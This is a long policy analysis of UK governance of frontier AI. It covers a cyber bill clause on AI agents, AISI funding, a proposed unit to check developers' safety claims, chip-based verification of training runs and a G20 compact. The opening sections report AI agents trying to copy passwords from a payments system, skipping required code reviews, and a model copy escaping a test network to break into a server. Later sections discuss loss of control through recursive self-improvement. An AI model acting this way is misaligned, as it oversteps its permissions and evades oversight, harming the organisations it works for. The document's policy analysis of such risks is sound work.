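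A bank's coding agent tries to copy passwords from the live payments system, and a filter stops it. Something very similar happened at Miller's company, HelmGuard, where agents also changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews, often 50 to 100 steps into a task.

The clause wouldn't apply, because the agent caused no harm and the cyber rules leave banks to the financial regulators. A bank must tell the Financial Conduct Authority about anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know, but the bank has to judge whether one blocked attempt counts. In November, the regulators began consulting on guidance that would encourage banks to use the National Cyber Security Centre's assessment framework. Anyone who wants banks to report near misses should therefore respond to that consultation instead of lobbying on the cyber bill.

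A laboratory in London is training its own model when a copy gets out of the test network and breaks into a small software company's server. The laboratory notices within an hour and shuts the copy down.

Training a model isn't an essential service, so the laboratory would be a regulated person only for some other reason, such as running a cloud service or being a critical supplier. If the software company isn't regulated either, the government might have no right to ask anyone what happened. If the agent had broken into a hospital instead, officials could start with the hospital's records, but their right to see the laboratory's records would depend on the regulations.

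The attack on Hugging Face was much like this case, so the clause might not have covered the incident that people say led to it. Hugging Face might count as a cloud service with British customers. Even then, it would have had to report the attack, while OpenAI, which had the records of what its agents did and why, might not have had to report anything.

### Too broad or too weak

Smith is right that Parliament examined the clause too quickly. Peers had a week between seeing it and adopting it. The Lords committee that checks new ministerial powers had reported on the bill on 21 July, and the latest impact assessment dated from May, so neither could take account of the clause. MPs debated the bill again in November, but by then they could consider only the changes the Lords had made. They will also be unable to amend the regulations.

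Her fear that ministers will use the clause to control foreign developers is less convincing. Narayan had just spent weeks persuading the White House to let AISI test American models again, so the government is unlikely to start by fining OpenAI. A future government might be bolder, which is a good reason to write the limits into the regulations now.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute made the opposite criticism on 12 October, before the clause existed. The government has since partly answered it by giving itself a new power, but her complaint that developers had no obligations still mostly holds. She also warned that incident reporting might apply only to the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services, and the hospital and training cases suggest she was right. The developer usually knows most about why an agent misbehaved, so if developers don't have to report, most reports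 will describe the damage without explaining its cause.

According to Miller, when Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example in the November debate, he had none ready and said he might have to reply by letter. Hugging Face and the Australian portal were obvious answers, so although ministers often forget things at the dispatch box, he may have avoided them because his lawyers weren't sure that either would count.

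Parliament publishes letters of this kind. Narayan took four weeks to answer MPs' questions after the Commons report stage in June, so at the same pace his reply to Onwurah would arrive just before Christmas. If the reply gives only an invented example, she should ask him to explain who would have had to report what, and to whom, in the attack on Hugging Face.

### The Office for Cyber Resilience

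Lord Birt thought the bill had a more basic fault because it divided the work among 12 regulators, each with its own sector. According to Pinsent Masons, he told the Lords that Britain needed "a single, focused, dedicated and expert regulator", to be called the Office for Cyber Resilience. It would cover public and private organisations and the companies that supply their technology, and could recommend adding new sectors to the rules. Baroness Harding and others either agreed or wanted one of the existing regulators to lead the rest. A paper published by UK Parliament includes an amendment tabled by Lord Clement-Jones that refers to a new clause on the Office. The government rejected the idea of a single regulator.

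AI agents strengthen Birt's argument. The same faulty agent could cause trouble at a hospital, a water company and a data centre in one week, and three regulators would each see only one odd incident. MPs had also doubted whether the regulators had enough staff and technical knowledge, and 12 regulators competing for the same few AI specialists will struggle to hire them.

But a new Office would take years to set up, and it would have to learn what sector regulators already know, such as how long a hospital can manage without its laboratory. The bill also deals with part of the problem by requiring companies to copy their incident reports to the National Cyber Security Centre, which can look for patterns across sectors. The centre lacks AISI's knowledge of how the models behave, but it could send AISI every report involving an AI agent on the day it arrives. The two bodies could probably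 agree to do that before the bill passes.

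## Making the case for public money

A minister can pay for a new team of testers without passing a law or making a company do anything, and Parliament almost never changes departments' budgets. On 12 October 2026 Narayan said only that the government was considering stronger AI laws, but twelve days later the Treasury announced hundreds of millions of pounds for AI.

Ministers can also take money away without passing a law. In August 2024 the new Labour government dropped £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. It said nobody had set the money aside. Ten months later it committed up to £750 million to an Edinburgh supercomputer, but a research team couldn't have kept its staff through a ten-month wait.

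### How the money is decided

*Spending Review 2025* (HM Treasury, 2025), the latest, covers day-to-day spending until 2028–29 and capital spending until 2029–30. Starmer's government planned the next review for 2027. Departments start preparing their bids months ahead, so an outsider should approach officials in the relevant department well before the Treasury asks for bids.

The annual Budget can add to those plans. The Treasury invites written submissions from outside government, usually due several weeks before the Chancellor's speech. The trade body techUK sent its submission in September 2026, and says in *Budget Bytes* (2026) that its requests included the extra money for AISI. techUK calls this "a welcome win", but the attack on Hugging Face had given the Treasury a strong reason to act anyway. A submission is most useful when it supports a bid the responsible department has already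 made, because Treasury officials will ask that department what it thinks.

Each department then divides its own budget. DSIT (2025) published its research allocations four months after the Spending Review, but called the figures "a guide" and reserved the right to move money away from underperforming work. The Treasury can also add money between Budgets. A memorandum published by UK Parliament shows that the Treasury gave DSIT about £156 million more for Eutelsat, a satellite company, after settling the department's budget.

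Research funders are another possible source of public money. UK Research and Innovation is due to receive £38.6 billion over four years. Ministers set its total budget and broad priorities, but expert reviewers normally choose the projects. A university team can therefore apply for a grant to study AI safety without first persuading a minister.

A large proposal also needs a business case, which the Treasury divides into five parts:

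- The strategic case explains why government should act and how the proposal fits its existing plans.
- The economic case compares the options and shows which gives the public the best value, using the Green Book.
- The commercial case shows that suppliers can provide what government needs on acceptable terms.
- The financial case sets out the yearly cost and which budget will pay it.
- The management case names the people who will run the project and explains how they will deal with delays and measure results.

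### The October 2026 Budget

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced most of the AI money on 24 October, four days before the Budget. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) quotes two further sums from the Budget document, for cyber defences and for a National Agentic Security Unit. The security items are:

| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
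| AISI | £120 million | More testing, research and technical standards |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab; £65 million for detecting outbreaks and developing treatments or vaccines |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in important computer networks |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | Using AI agents to defend networks |
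| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigating and responding to incidents caused by AI agents |
| Cyber defences | £154 million | May include the centre and the Cyber Shield |

The £500 million that 10 Downing Street later cited for AI testing, cyber defences and public services is hard to match to these items. Without the biosecurity money, the items in the table come to £444 million, or £314 million if the £154 million already includes the centre and the Cyber Shield. Adding the biosecurity money raises these totals to £609 million and £479 million. The £479 million total is closest to £500 million, but Downing Street's description doesn't mention biosecurity. The £500 million is only part of the AI package, which techUK puts at more than £700 million, including investment in British companies and help for people to use AI.

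Downing Street said £200 million came from the last Spending Review, but it is just as unclear which money it meant. The sum could be most of the £210 million plan described in Computer Weekly's *UK government to spend £210m on public sector cyber resilience* (2026), or part of AISI's own budget.

The Treasury doesn't say how many years AISI's £120 million has to last, though it says the AI Economics Institute's £23 million covers three. DSIT had planned to give AISI £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30 "to maintain current operations", down from £66 million in 2025–26. If the new money covers the three years from April 2027, AISI will have £100 million a year. If it covers two, AISI will have £120 million a year, followed by a sudden drop. An MP could settle this with a written question, and anyone asking for more money for AISI needs to know the answer first.

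Even the higher figure is small compared with what the companies spend. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, so AISI's £60 million would have paid for roughly four days of it. AISI will never be able to repeat most of a developer's experiments, so it has to choose tests that depend more on expertise than on computing power.

The AI Biosecurity Lab is separate from AISI. It will be an independent non-profit that uses AI to detect and study biological threats, according to Arab48's *بريطانيا تنشئ مختبرًا للأمن البيولوجي بدعم من "أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك"* (2026). The £300 million in the headline of Paul's *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics* consists of £100 million of public money and up to £200 million of support from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly credits for using their models. The lab can't pay virologists with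 credits, and the credits probably cost the companies less than their stated value. The lab will also depend on companies whose models might help someone make a biological weapon, so its board should be free to publish findings that embarrass them.

Ben Spencer, the shadow AI minister, called the package a "shopping list of projects", according to The News International's *World's first AI-powered lab aims to prevent future pandemics*. This is a reasonable complaint about the agents unit, whose job is very similar to that of the incident team Narayan promised two weeks earlier. Anyone making a new proposal will have to show that it doesn't duplicate either one.

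### A unit to check safety claims

Developers often publish safety claims when they release a model, for example that it refuses at least 99 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons. A 30-person unit in AISI could choose the most important claims, repeat the tests and publish whether the results supported the claims. To check the biological weapons claim, it could send the model 300 new requests. A model that answered 1 per cent of such requests would have only about a 5 per cent chance of refusing all 300.

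The unit would employ 20 technical specialists, plus ten lawyers, managers and security staff paid £55,000 each. Its cost depends most on the specialists' pay. This estimate uses £65,000 for ordinary civil service pay and £110,000 for AISI's present rates, based on the range of about £65,000 to £145,000 that AISI advertised for technical jobs in 2025. AI companies in London often pay far more. A rough figure for a comparable job there is £280,000, excluding any shares.

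Pensions and national insurance add 40 per cent to ordinary pay and 15 per cent to any pay above it. Renting 128 AI chips all year at $2 an hour each costs about £1.7 million, and using the developers' models might cost another £300,000. For the first year, the estimate assumes that the unit is half staffed on average and needs half the computing.

| Three-year cost, £ million | Civil service pay | AISI pay | Company pay |
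|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6.5 | 9.1 | 18.8 |
| Computing | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Secure offices and equipment | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Security clearance | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Recruitment, travel and outside experts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Contingency (15 per cent) | 2.1 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| **Total** | **16.2** | **19.2** | **30.4** |

At AISI's rates, the unit would cost about £7 million a year once fully staffed. Its total cost over three years would be less than a sixth of the £120 million, so a proposer could ask AISI to pay for the unit from that sum instead of asking the Treasury for new money.

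Waiving the pay limits altogether would add another £11 million. The Chief Secretary to the Treasury has to approve very high public salaries, and ministers don't like having to justify paying an engineer more than the Prime Minister. But low pay can make each year of a specialist's work more expensive. If ordinary civil service pay attracted only eight of the 20 specialists, and the unit spent the same on computing and offices, it would cost £13 million, or about £650,000 for each year of a specialist's work. The fully staffed unit would cost about £610,000 per specialist per year on company pay, and about £380,000 on AISI pay.

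Hiring may therefore limit the unit more than its budget does. Security clearance fees are low, but the highest level of clearance can take months and normally requires ten years' residence in Britain, which rules out many of the best candidates. The unit would also achieve little if it filled its posts with AISI's existing testers. It would be better to start with ten specialists on AISI pay, including some on loan from universities, and seek a waiver for the few posts that nobody suitable will take.

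The unit should be judged on whether its checks are quick enough to be useful. A reasonable target is 30 checks a year once the unit is fully staffed, with most results published within 30 days of a model's release. It should also record how often developers corrected a claim or a safeguard after a check, because counting only failed claims would reward the unit for choosing claims that are easy to disprove.

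### Research on verification

A test of a finished model can't show whether its developer is secretly training a more dangerous one. Verification researchers are looking for ways to find out. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they are working on. The developer would keep records of its training runs. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and check that they matched the declared runs, repeating small parts of the training if necessary.

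Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer used 1 per cent of its chips for a hidden run, inspectors would have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting it by sampling 300, provided that each chip used had recorded a fingerprint of the run. But the owner of the chips might tamper with them, or use others that the inspectors don't know about. The method also has to let inspectors check a model without enabling them to steal it.

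Britain has useful expertise here. Arm, based in Cambridge, designs processors that companies use worldwide. Researchers at Cambridge University helped develop CHERI, a chip design that stops many common kinds of hacking. In 2019 the government committed £70 million to getting this technology into use, alongside a promised £117 million from industry. Arm released prototype boards in 2022, about 12 years after the research began. That long lead time is a good reason to start work on verification before anyone needs it. Leading AI chips are mostly American designs, though, so a British invention would be of little use unless companies such as Nvidia adopted it.

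Infosecurity Magazine reported that Narayan has suggested using this expertise. The government calls verification an important part of reducing serious AI risks, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026), but the Treasury's announcement includes no separate sum for it. The £18 million Advanced Chip Design Academy is meant to develop skills and connect British research with chip manufacturers. A government scheme that pays companies to develop new products received at least £60 million more, to be shared between healthcare and AI security, assurance and adoption. techUK points out that the government's plan for independent AI assurance still has no funding line.

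A sensible first request would be £10 million over three years from that scheme for a trial on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 AI chips. One team would try to hide a training run on 54 of the chips, and another would try to find it. If the second team kept failing even on a machine the government pays for, ministers would know not to rely on its methods in a private data centre.

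### Should developers pay?

Testing helps developers find faults in their own products, so it seems unfair for taxpayers to pay for it. Developers should pay for the routine tests that any careful company would run. A compulsory levy would be a better way to fund independent tests than letting companies pay testers of their choice, because a company couldn't reduce the levy when it disliked a result.

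The levy on gambling companies is a good precedent. The Gambling Act 2005 let ministers impose one, but for nearly 20 years they relied on voluntary contributions, and some companies paid very little. The levy began in April 2025. Ministers expected it to raise about £100 million a year for treatment, prevention and research.

A levy on AI developers could be based on their sales in Britain. For illustration, if those sales came to £2 billion a year, a 3 per cent levy would raise £60 million, the same as AISI's planned budget before the increase. Britain has taxed some digital companies on their British revenue since 2020, so the method is feasible. But the United States has repeatedly objected to that tax and might object to this levy too. A developer that gives its model away would also pay little or nothing, however dangerous the model was.

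The October Budget shows how quickly the Treasury can raise money from one industry. LBC's *Chancellor unveils £100 energy bills relief for millions* (2026) reports that banks will pay an extra 3 per cent surcharge for 15 months from January, to help pay for support with energy bills. Ministers only had to raise the rate of an existing surcharge, but an AI levy would need a new law and a definition of who pays, so it couldn't replace AISI's public funding soon. The best time to create one would be with the regulator that the business committee wants, since the Financial Conduct Authority charges the firms it regulates for its running costs.

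### Is the money new, and does it change anything?

Governments sometimes announce the same money more than once. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* says that AISI's £240 million for the four years from 2026–27 was part of the £2 billion for the government's wider AI plan, so adding the two would count AISI's money twice. The security minister had announced the Cyber Shield by April 2026, months before the Budget funded its first phase. techUK says the Budget also repackaged existing money for quantum technology, but describes the money for AI security and cyber defence as new.

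AISI's £120 million is probably new as well, because the Treasury calls it "additional" and DSIT's 2025 plan doesn't include it. Ministers could still offset some of the increase by cutting the £60 million a year that AISI was already due to receive. According to LBC's *Budget at a glance*, the same Budget funds defence partly through "capital reprioritisation" across Whitehall. That could affect research, which government accounts treat as capital spending.

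The most serious objection is that testing achieves nothing if the government can't act on the results. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and that no developer has yet been punished for failing to contain them. More money for AISI wouldn't have changed that or got it access to Mythos 5.1 in September.

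But developers have fixed faults that AISI found, and its advice helped to change Burnham's mind about AI. Government can also act on what it learns about its own systems. Narayan said the government's vulnerability-monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix weaknesses from 50 days to eight, which required no power over any AI company. The claims unit would be weaker because it would need developers to cooperate. Its funding agreement should therefore let it publish the names of companies that refuse checks and the claims it wanted to test.

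## Proposals for international agreement

The UK can fund more tests in London, but most frontier developers are abroad, where British ministers can't give them orders. Through diplomacy, ministers can persuade another government to use its own powers, get promises from the companies, write standards that other countries adopt, or arrange for states to share warnings and test results, but each of these requires the consent of other governments or companies.

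In September Darren Jones, the former Cabinet Office minister, asked Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD for a treaty on developing superintelligence safely. The Cabinet Office agreed that no country can tackle AI's risks alone but did not offer to negotiate a treaty, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

### AISI's letter and recursive self-improvement

Burnham's case for an agreement rests largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop a more capable successor without human help, and the successor then does the same. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, describes an earlier stage that companies have already reached. At this stage, AI agents write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge the results.

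How much this speeds up research depends on how much work is left for people. If AI did 26 per cent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, unless something else, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, slowed it down.

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a letter dated 29 November, which No 10 published the next day. They wrote that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times. They also found "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

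Inc. Russia, a business magazine, summarises the figures behind the letter. In August, Claude models did most of the work on 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The average OpenAI researcher now manages agents that do nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. Anthropic has not yet recorded a fully autonomous process for developing a new model.

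The directors also described a danger that doesn't require full automation. If agents produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and a mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Outsiders might not find out for months, because companies increasingly use their best models internally long before releasing them.

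The directors did not claim to know when progress would accelerate or by how much. They accepted that shortages of computing power or training data could slow it, as could AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. Much of their data came from the developers themselves, and OpenAI's figure doesn't show how much of the agents' work was useful. The letter is therefore better evidence that AI research is being automated quickly than of how soon people might lose control.

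### The four guardrails and the Manchester Compact

Burnham told MPs on 30 November that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. As 10 Downing Street describes them, the four guardrails he wants countries to agree are:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
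- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI benefits the public, for example through science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The first is the most important. If AISI's directors are right, nobody yet knows how to guarantee it for much more capable systems, though a government could promise to make developers try. The fourth covers too much for anyone to check. The second and third are the easiest to turn into duties, and some developers may accept them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in November for AI laws that include testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK.

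AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Inc. Russia describes them as draft voluntary standards for the industry, covering how developers monitor advanced models, how open they are about automated research and how they manage risk. As voluntary standards, they will be international only if other countries adopt them.

Burnham had outlined his method at the United Nations in September. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that he recalled the G20 setting up small working groups during the 2008 financial crisis to agree principles, which each country then put into practice. The method had some success. In 2009 G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board, which cannot compel countries to act but gets its members to review one another's financial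 rules.

### The King's principles

On 4 December the King presented ten principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, with Burnham and industry leaders present. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others helped develop them, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* calls them the Dumfries House Principles, after the Scottish house where the King first brought the companies together on 17 September. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that ran the discussions, says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

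One principle is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". *The king and AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in September Amodei had just suggested that companies and countries might coordinate a slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought each company should decide for itself when a product was safe enough. Anthropic and Nvidia could both accept the principle without settling this disagreement. The principle also sets no deadline or specific duty, so nobody could show that a company had broken it.

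The meetings may be more useful than the text. According to Reporter, the September guests included American executives and the chair of China's expert committee on AI governance. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI, quoted in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), thinks people come partly for the prestige of Buckingham Palace and partly because Britain is independent of the two AI superpowers. But neither the executives nor the committee chair could commit a government to anything.

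### What earlier summits produced

The Bletchley summit of November 2023 produced two agreements. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, affirmed that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". The other agreement was between developers and a smaller group of countries, not including China, and covered testing before release.

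The governments at the Bletchley summit also commissioned a scientific report on AI's risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The UK government said that South Korea and France had agreed to host the next summits.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish, before the Paris summit, safety frameworks setting out what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would keep their models below it. Four more companies joined later. In March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, the research group METR counted 12 companies that had published a framework. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu were among those that hadn't. xAI had published only a draft, which it finished in August.

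Companies also promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their limits. It is hard to say whether they have kept this promise, because each company sets its own limits and decides whether its models have reached them. The promise to be transparent was easier to check. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish safety information about it until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking this promise, which the company denied.

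About 60 countries, including China, signed the declaration in Paris in February 2025, but Britain and the United States declined. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough on national security. The King's principles arguably have similar weaknesses. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including Britain and the United States, endorsed a declaration, but its commitments were voluntary.

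The commitments that lasted usually gave a particular group a task and the means to do it. The scientific report has a chair and a secretariat, and the government institutes that formed a network after Seoul have run joint tests. Publishing a safety framework was also a task with a deadline, and most of the companies managed it. But the summits do not deserve all the credit, since AISI has lasted mainly because successive British governments paid for it.

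### Turning one guardrail into a proposal

"Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks" leaves out who the experts are, who chooses them and what they may see. A version that governments could accept or refuse might read:

> Each participating state will name a public testing body by 31 March 2028. From 1 October 2028, it will require frontier developers based or selling in its territory to let a joint team from two of these bodies check the evidence for their main safety claims. The team will check this evidence before each major release, and every six months for models the developer uses only internally. It will publish its findings within 30 days, leaving out dangerous details.

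The six-monthly check covers the prolonged internal use that worries AISI's directors. Two bodies, one from the developer's home country and one from abroad, are better than one because each can watch the other. A government might be lenient with its own country's leading company, while a company might fear that a foreign team would steal its secrets.

An annex would have to settle the details:

| Question | Possible answer |
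|---|---|
| Which developers? | Any that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or that two testing bodies designate |
| What can the team see? | The model with its safeguards switched off, internal test results and the incident log, all on the developer's own servers |
| What do states owe one another? | Each accepts a joint team's findings instead of repeating the tests |
| What if a developer refuses? | The team publishes the refusal, and participating governments stop buying from the developer |
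| Who checks the states? | Two other members review each state every year, as the Financial Stability Board's members do |

States would save a lot of work by accepting one another's findings. If ten states each assigned six specialists to the same model for four weeks, the work would take 240 specialist-weeks. A joint team of eight working for four weeks would take 32. A developer could still mislead the team by hiding a training run, and detecting that would require methods for inspecting chips that researchers are still developing.

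Not every G20 member could send inspectors. For example, neither American companies nor British ministers would let Russian officials into a frontier laboratory. The compact should therefore have two parts, as at Bletchley: a principle that all members endorse, and an annex for the countries willing to carry out the checks.

### If the United States or China stays out

If the United States didn't join, the annex could still apply to American companies when they sell in participating countries. The EU would be the most valuable partner, because its AI Act already lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to help. But if the White House told a company to keep a model from foreign testers, as it reportedly did in September, participating countries might lose access to the best models for cyber defence.

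Companies could also move their training outside the group. The economists Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman found that after the G20 put pressure on tax havens in 2009, many depositors moved their money to havens that had signed fewer agreements. Data centres are much harder to move than bank deposits, but a company might avoid building its next one in a country that inspects them.

If China didn't join, AISI and its partners could still test open-weight Chinese models after release without permission and publish their findings. They couldn't check a model before its release or see how the developer used it internally. American companies would also object that the checks delayed them but not their Chinese rivals.

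Britain could begin without waiting for a compact. The AI Security Institute (AISI) could ask Google DeepMind in London to accept one joint check of a model by 30 June 2027, with a tester from Germany or Australia on the team. AISI strengthened its partnership with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and published a joint statement on AI safety with Germany in June, so the officials already know one another. The check would also put into practice Burnham's offer to share AISI's expertise with other countries. It would show whether two governments can inspect a model together without leaking its secrets, how long that takes and what it costs, all of which other governments will ask about. Because the check would be voluntary, it wouldn't show that a reluctant company would cooperate.

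### When outsiders can influence the text

By the time leaders arrive on 27 November, officials will have agreed nearly all of the text. Each leader has a personal representative, called a sherpa, who negotiates it through the year with help from working groups and ministers' meetings. Outside organisations send recommendations through recognised advisory groups, including Business 20, Civil 20, Labour 20 and Think 20, which brings together think tanks. The host country decides how much attention to give these groups.

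The dates below assume that Britain follows the usual pattern.

| Period | What happens | Most useful contribution |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | AISI publishes its standards; leaders meet in Miami | Comments on definitions and on what an outsider could check |
| January–February 2027 | Britain takes over the presidency and sets priorities | A one-page proposal to the officials preparing the AI talks; evidence to the Commons committee |
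| March–June | Working groups and advisory groups draft recommendations | Wording for an annex, and results from a trial check |
| July–September | Ministers meet and sherpas negotiate a draft | Support from a second government |
| October–November | Sherpas settle disputed phrases | Compromises on wording |

Alongside *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a call for evidence on Britain's role in securing a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027. A convention is normally a binding treaty, whereas G20 communiqués are not legally binding, so a submission should say which commitments need a treaty. The duty to admit inspectors might need one if governments want it to survive a change of president, but the testing bodies could agree their methods without a treaty. Submissions should go in early, since the committee has asked ministers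 to publish their G20 objectives by mid-February.

A proposal from a London think tank will look like a British proposal to everyone else. It will do better if a group in Canada, Japan or India gives the same text to its own government.

### Broker or dependant

Supporters of Burnham's plan think Britain can bring the two AI powers together because it has technical experts the companies respect and isn't competing to lead the field. Robert Booth of the Guardian, quoted in The Week, compares the role Burnham and the King want for Britain with Harold Macmillan's between Kennedy and Khrushchev. In January a peer asked whether ministers were making full use of Britain's "considerable convening power", according to Westminster Brief. The G20 is also the right size for a deal. It has 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, and makes up 85 per cent of the world economy, according to the Cabinet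 Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*. Its members include the home governments of nearly every frontier developer.

The comparison with Macmillan is not entirely encouraging. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections. Britain also had its own nuclear weapons to bargain with. G20 leaders controlled the money they pledged in 2009, but they don't control frontier AI models.

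Critics can point out that the G20 works by consensus and that its members currently agree on very little. At a G20 event in Atlanta in October, European diplomats refused even to be photographed with Russia's foreign minister, according to Lisa Hornung's *Burnham: Putin not invited to next year's G20 in Manchester*. Burnham himself said that getting the United States and China to agree on supervising AI "feels challenging". Hornung also reports that Trump has rejected calls for stricter federal oversight, and that China is suspicious of American companies' calls to cooperate on a slowdown.

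Britain also depends on American models, and needs companies' consent to test them. On 22 September, The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* reported concern that Anthropic had kept its latest model from AISI. Britain may therefore hesitate to press the White House for inspections. British negotiators will also find it awkward to ask other governments for compulsory checks that Parliament hasn't introduced at home.

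The critics are probably right about the full G20, where one reluctant member can get a deadline removed from the text. The other members can go ahead without that country, as most did when the United States boycotted the 2025 Johannesburg summit, but an AI agreement without the United States would lose much of its value. The case for Britain as a broker is stronger for a smaller group that signs an annex.

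Supporters could claim success if two conditions were met by 28 November 2027. The United States and at least five other governments would need to have agreed to joint checks, with named testing bodies and a starting date, and at least one American developer would need to have been through a trial. China's agreement to a shared way of reporting serious incidents would be a further success. The critics would be right if the compact only "encouraged" developers to be transparent, named no one to check them and let each country decide what counted as independent. If Britain, the EU and a few others agreed to checks but the United States refused, the critics would have been right about the G20 but too pessimistic about what Britain could arrange outside it.

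## Following a proposal after it is accepted

A government can drop a policy even after Parliament has legislated for it, so people who stop following it at that point may miss the outcome. In April 2017 Parliament passed the Digital Economy Act, which required pornography websites to check that their British users were adults. Ministers chose a regulator, the regulator published guidance, and the government set a start date of 15 July 2019. Ministers then postponed the start because they had failed to notify the European Commission, and that October they dropped the scheme without bringing it into force. Similar checks became compulsory only in July 2025, under a different Act.

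### From announcement to effect

A new power usually goes through the stages below, though some overlap.

| Stage | What happens | What an outsider can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the consultation | Officials choose the questions and often a preferred option | Almost anything, including which questions they ask |
| Consultation | Companies, experts and the public respond | Definitions, thresholds and exemptions |
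| Secondary legislation | Ministers lay the final rules before Parliament | Very little, though a peer can ask the minister to explain a phrase |
| Commencement | A minister sets the date when the law takes effect | The date, and which duties start first |
| Guidance | The regulator explains what it expects | Examples, reporting forms and what counts as reasonable |
| Hiring | The regulator finds staff to do the work | Job descriptions; outside experts can also go on loan |
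| Enforcement | The regulator decides which cases to pursue | Which cases it hears about |
| Review | Ministers compare the results with the aims | Whether they amend the rules, extend them or let them lapse |

The best time to influence the substance of a policy is before the consultation opens. The data protection regulator's call for evidence on AI agents ran from 8 October to 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). By the time it opened, the regulator had chosen six themes and set out its current expectations on each. A group whose trustees needed a month to approve a response would have had about two weeks to write it.

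Guidance deserves more attention than campaigners usually give it. The financial regulators' proposed cyber guidance contains no new rules, but A&O Shearman expects it to shape how supervisors judge whether senior managers took reasonable steps to protect their firms. If the final version included an example of a bank logging everything its AI agents do, most banks would probably keep similar logs to avoid having to explain why they had none.

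Enforcement depends on the regulator's staff and its willingness to act. During the Commons committee stage of the cyber bill, one speaker said regulators lacked "the resources, the teeth and sometimes even the will" to enforce the existing cyber rules (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). The speaker added that uncertainty about which incidents to report would greatly increase the burden on companies and regulators.

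Delay also does more damage in AI than in most subjects. ITPro reports AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every five months or less. If it doubled every five months, that length would grow about twelvefold during an 18-month implementation. Regulations should therefore avoid thresholds based on what today's agents can do, and ministers should review the regulations after one year rather than the more usual five.

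### The AI agent regulations

The cyber bill's clause on AI agents leaves most of the detail to regulations. The government will consult industry, according to Telecompaper, but it had announced no consultation date by early December. Until it does, the best clue to what ministers want may be a delegated powers memorandum, which explains why a bill gives ministers each power. UK Parliament lists memoranda on this bill from June and August, but both came before the clause, so anyone preparing a response would need to look for a later one.

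The regulations, or the guidance that follows, will have to settle at least six questions:

- **What is an AI agent?** Legal 500 describes agents as systems that complete tasks, use tools and interact with websites, often with limited human oversight. That would include a shop's refund assistant.
- **When has someone lost oversight or control of one?**
- **Does an incident have to cause harm?** If near misses count, officials need to say how near.
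- **Who has to answer questions?** The bill can cover a company based abroad if it provides relevant services in the UK, as Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains, but the developer of the agent may not provide any of those services.
- **How quickly must they answer, and to whom?**
- **Can a regulator use the answers to impose a fine?** If it can, companies will say less.

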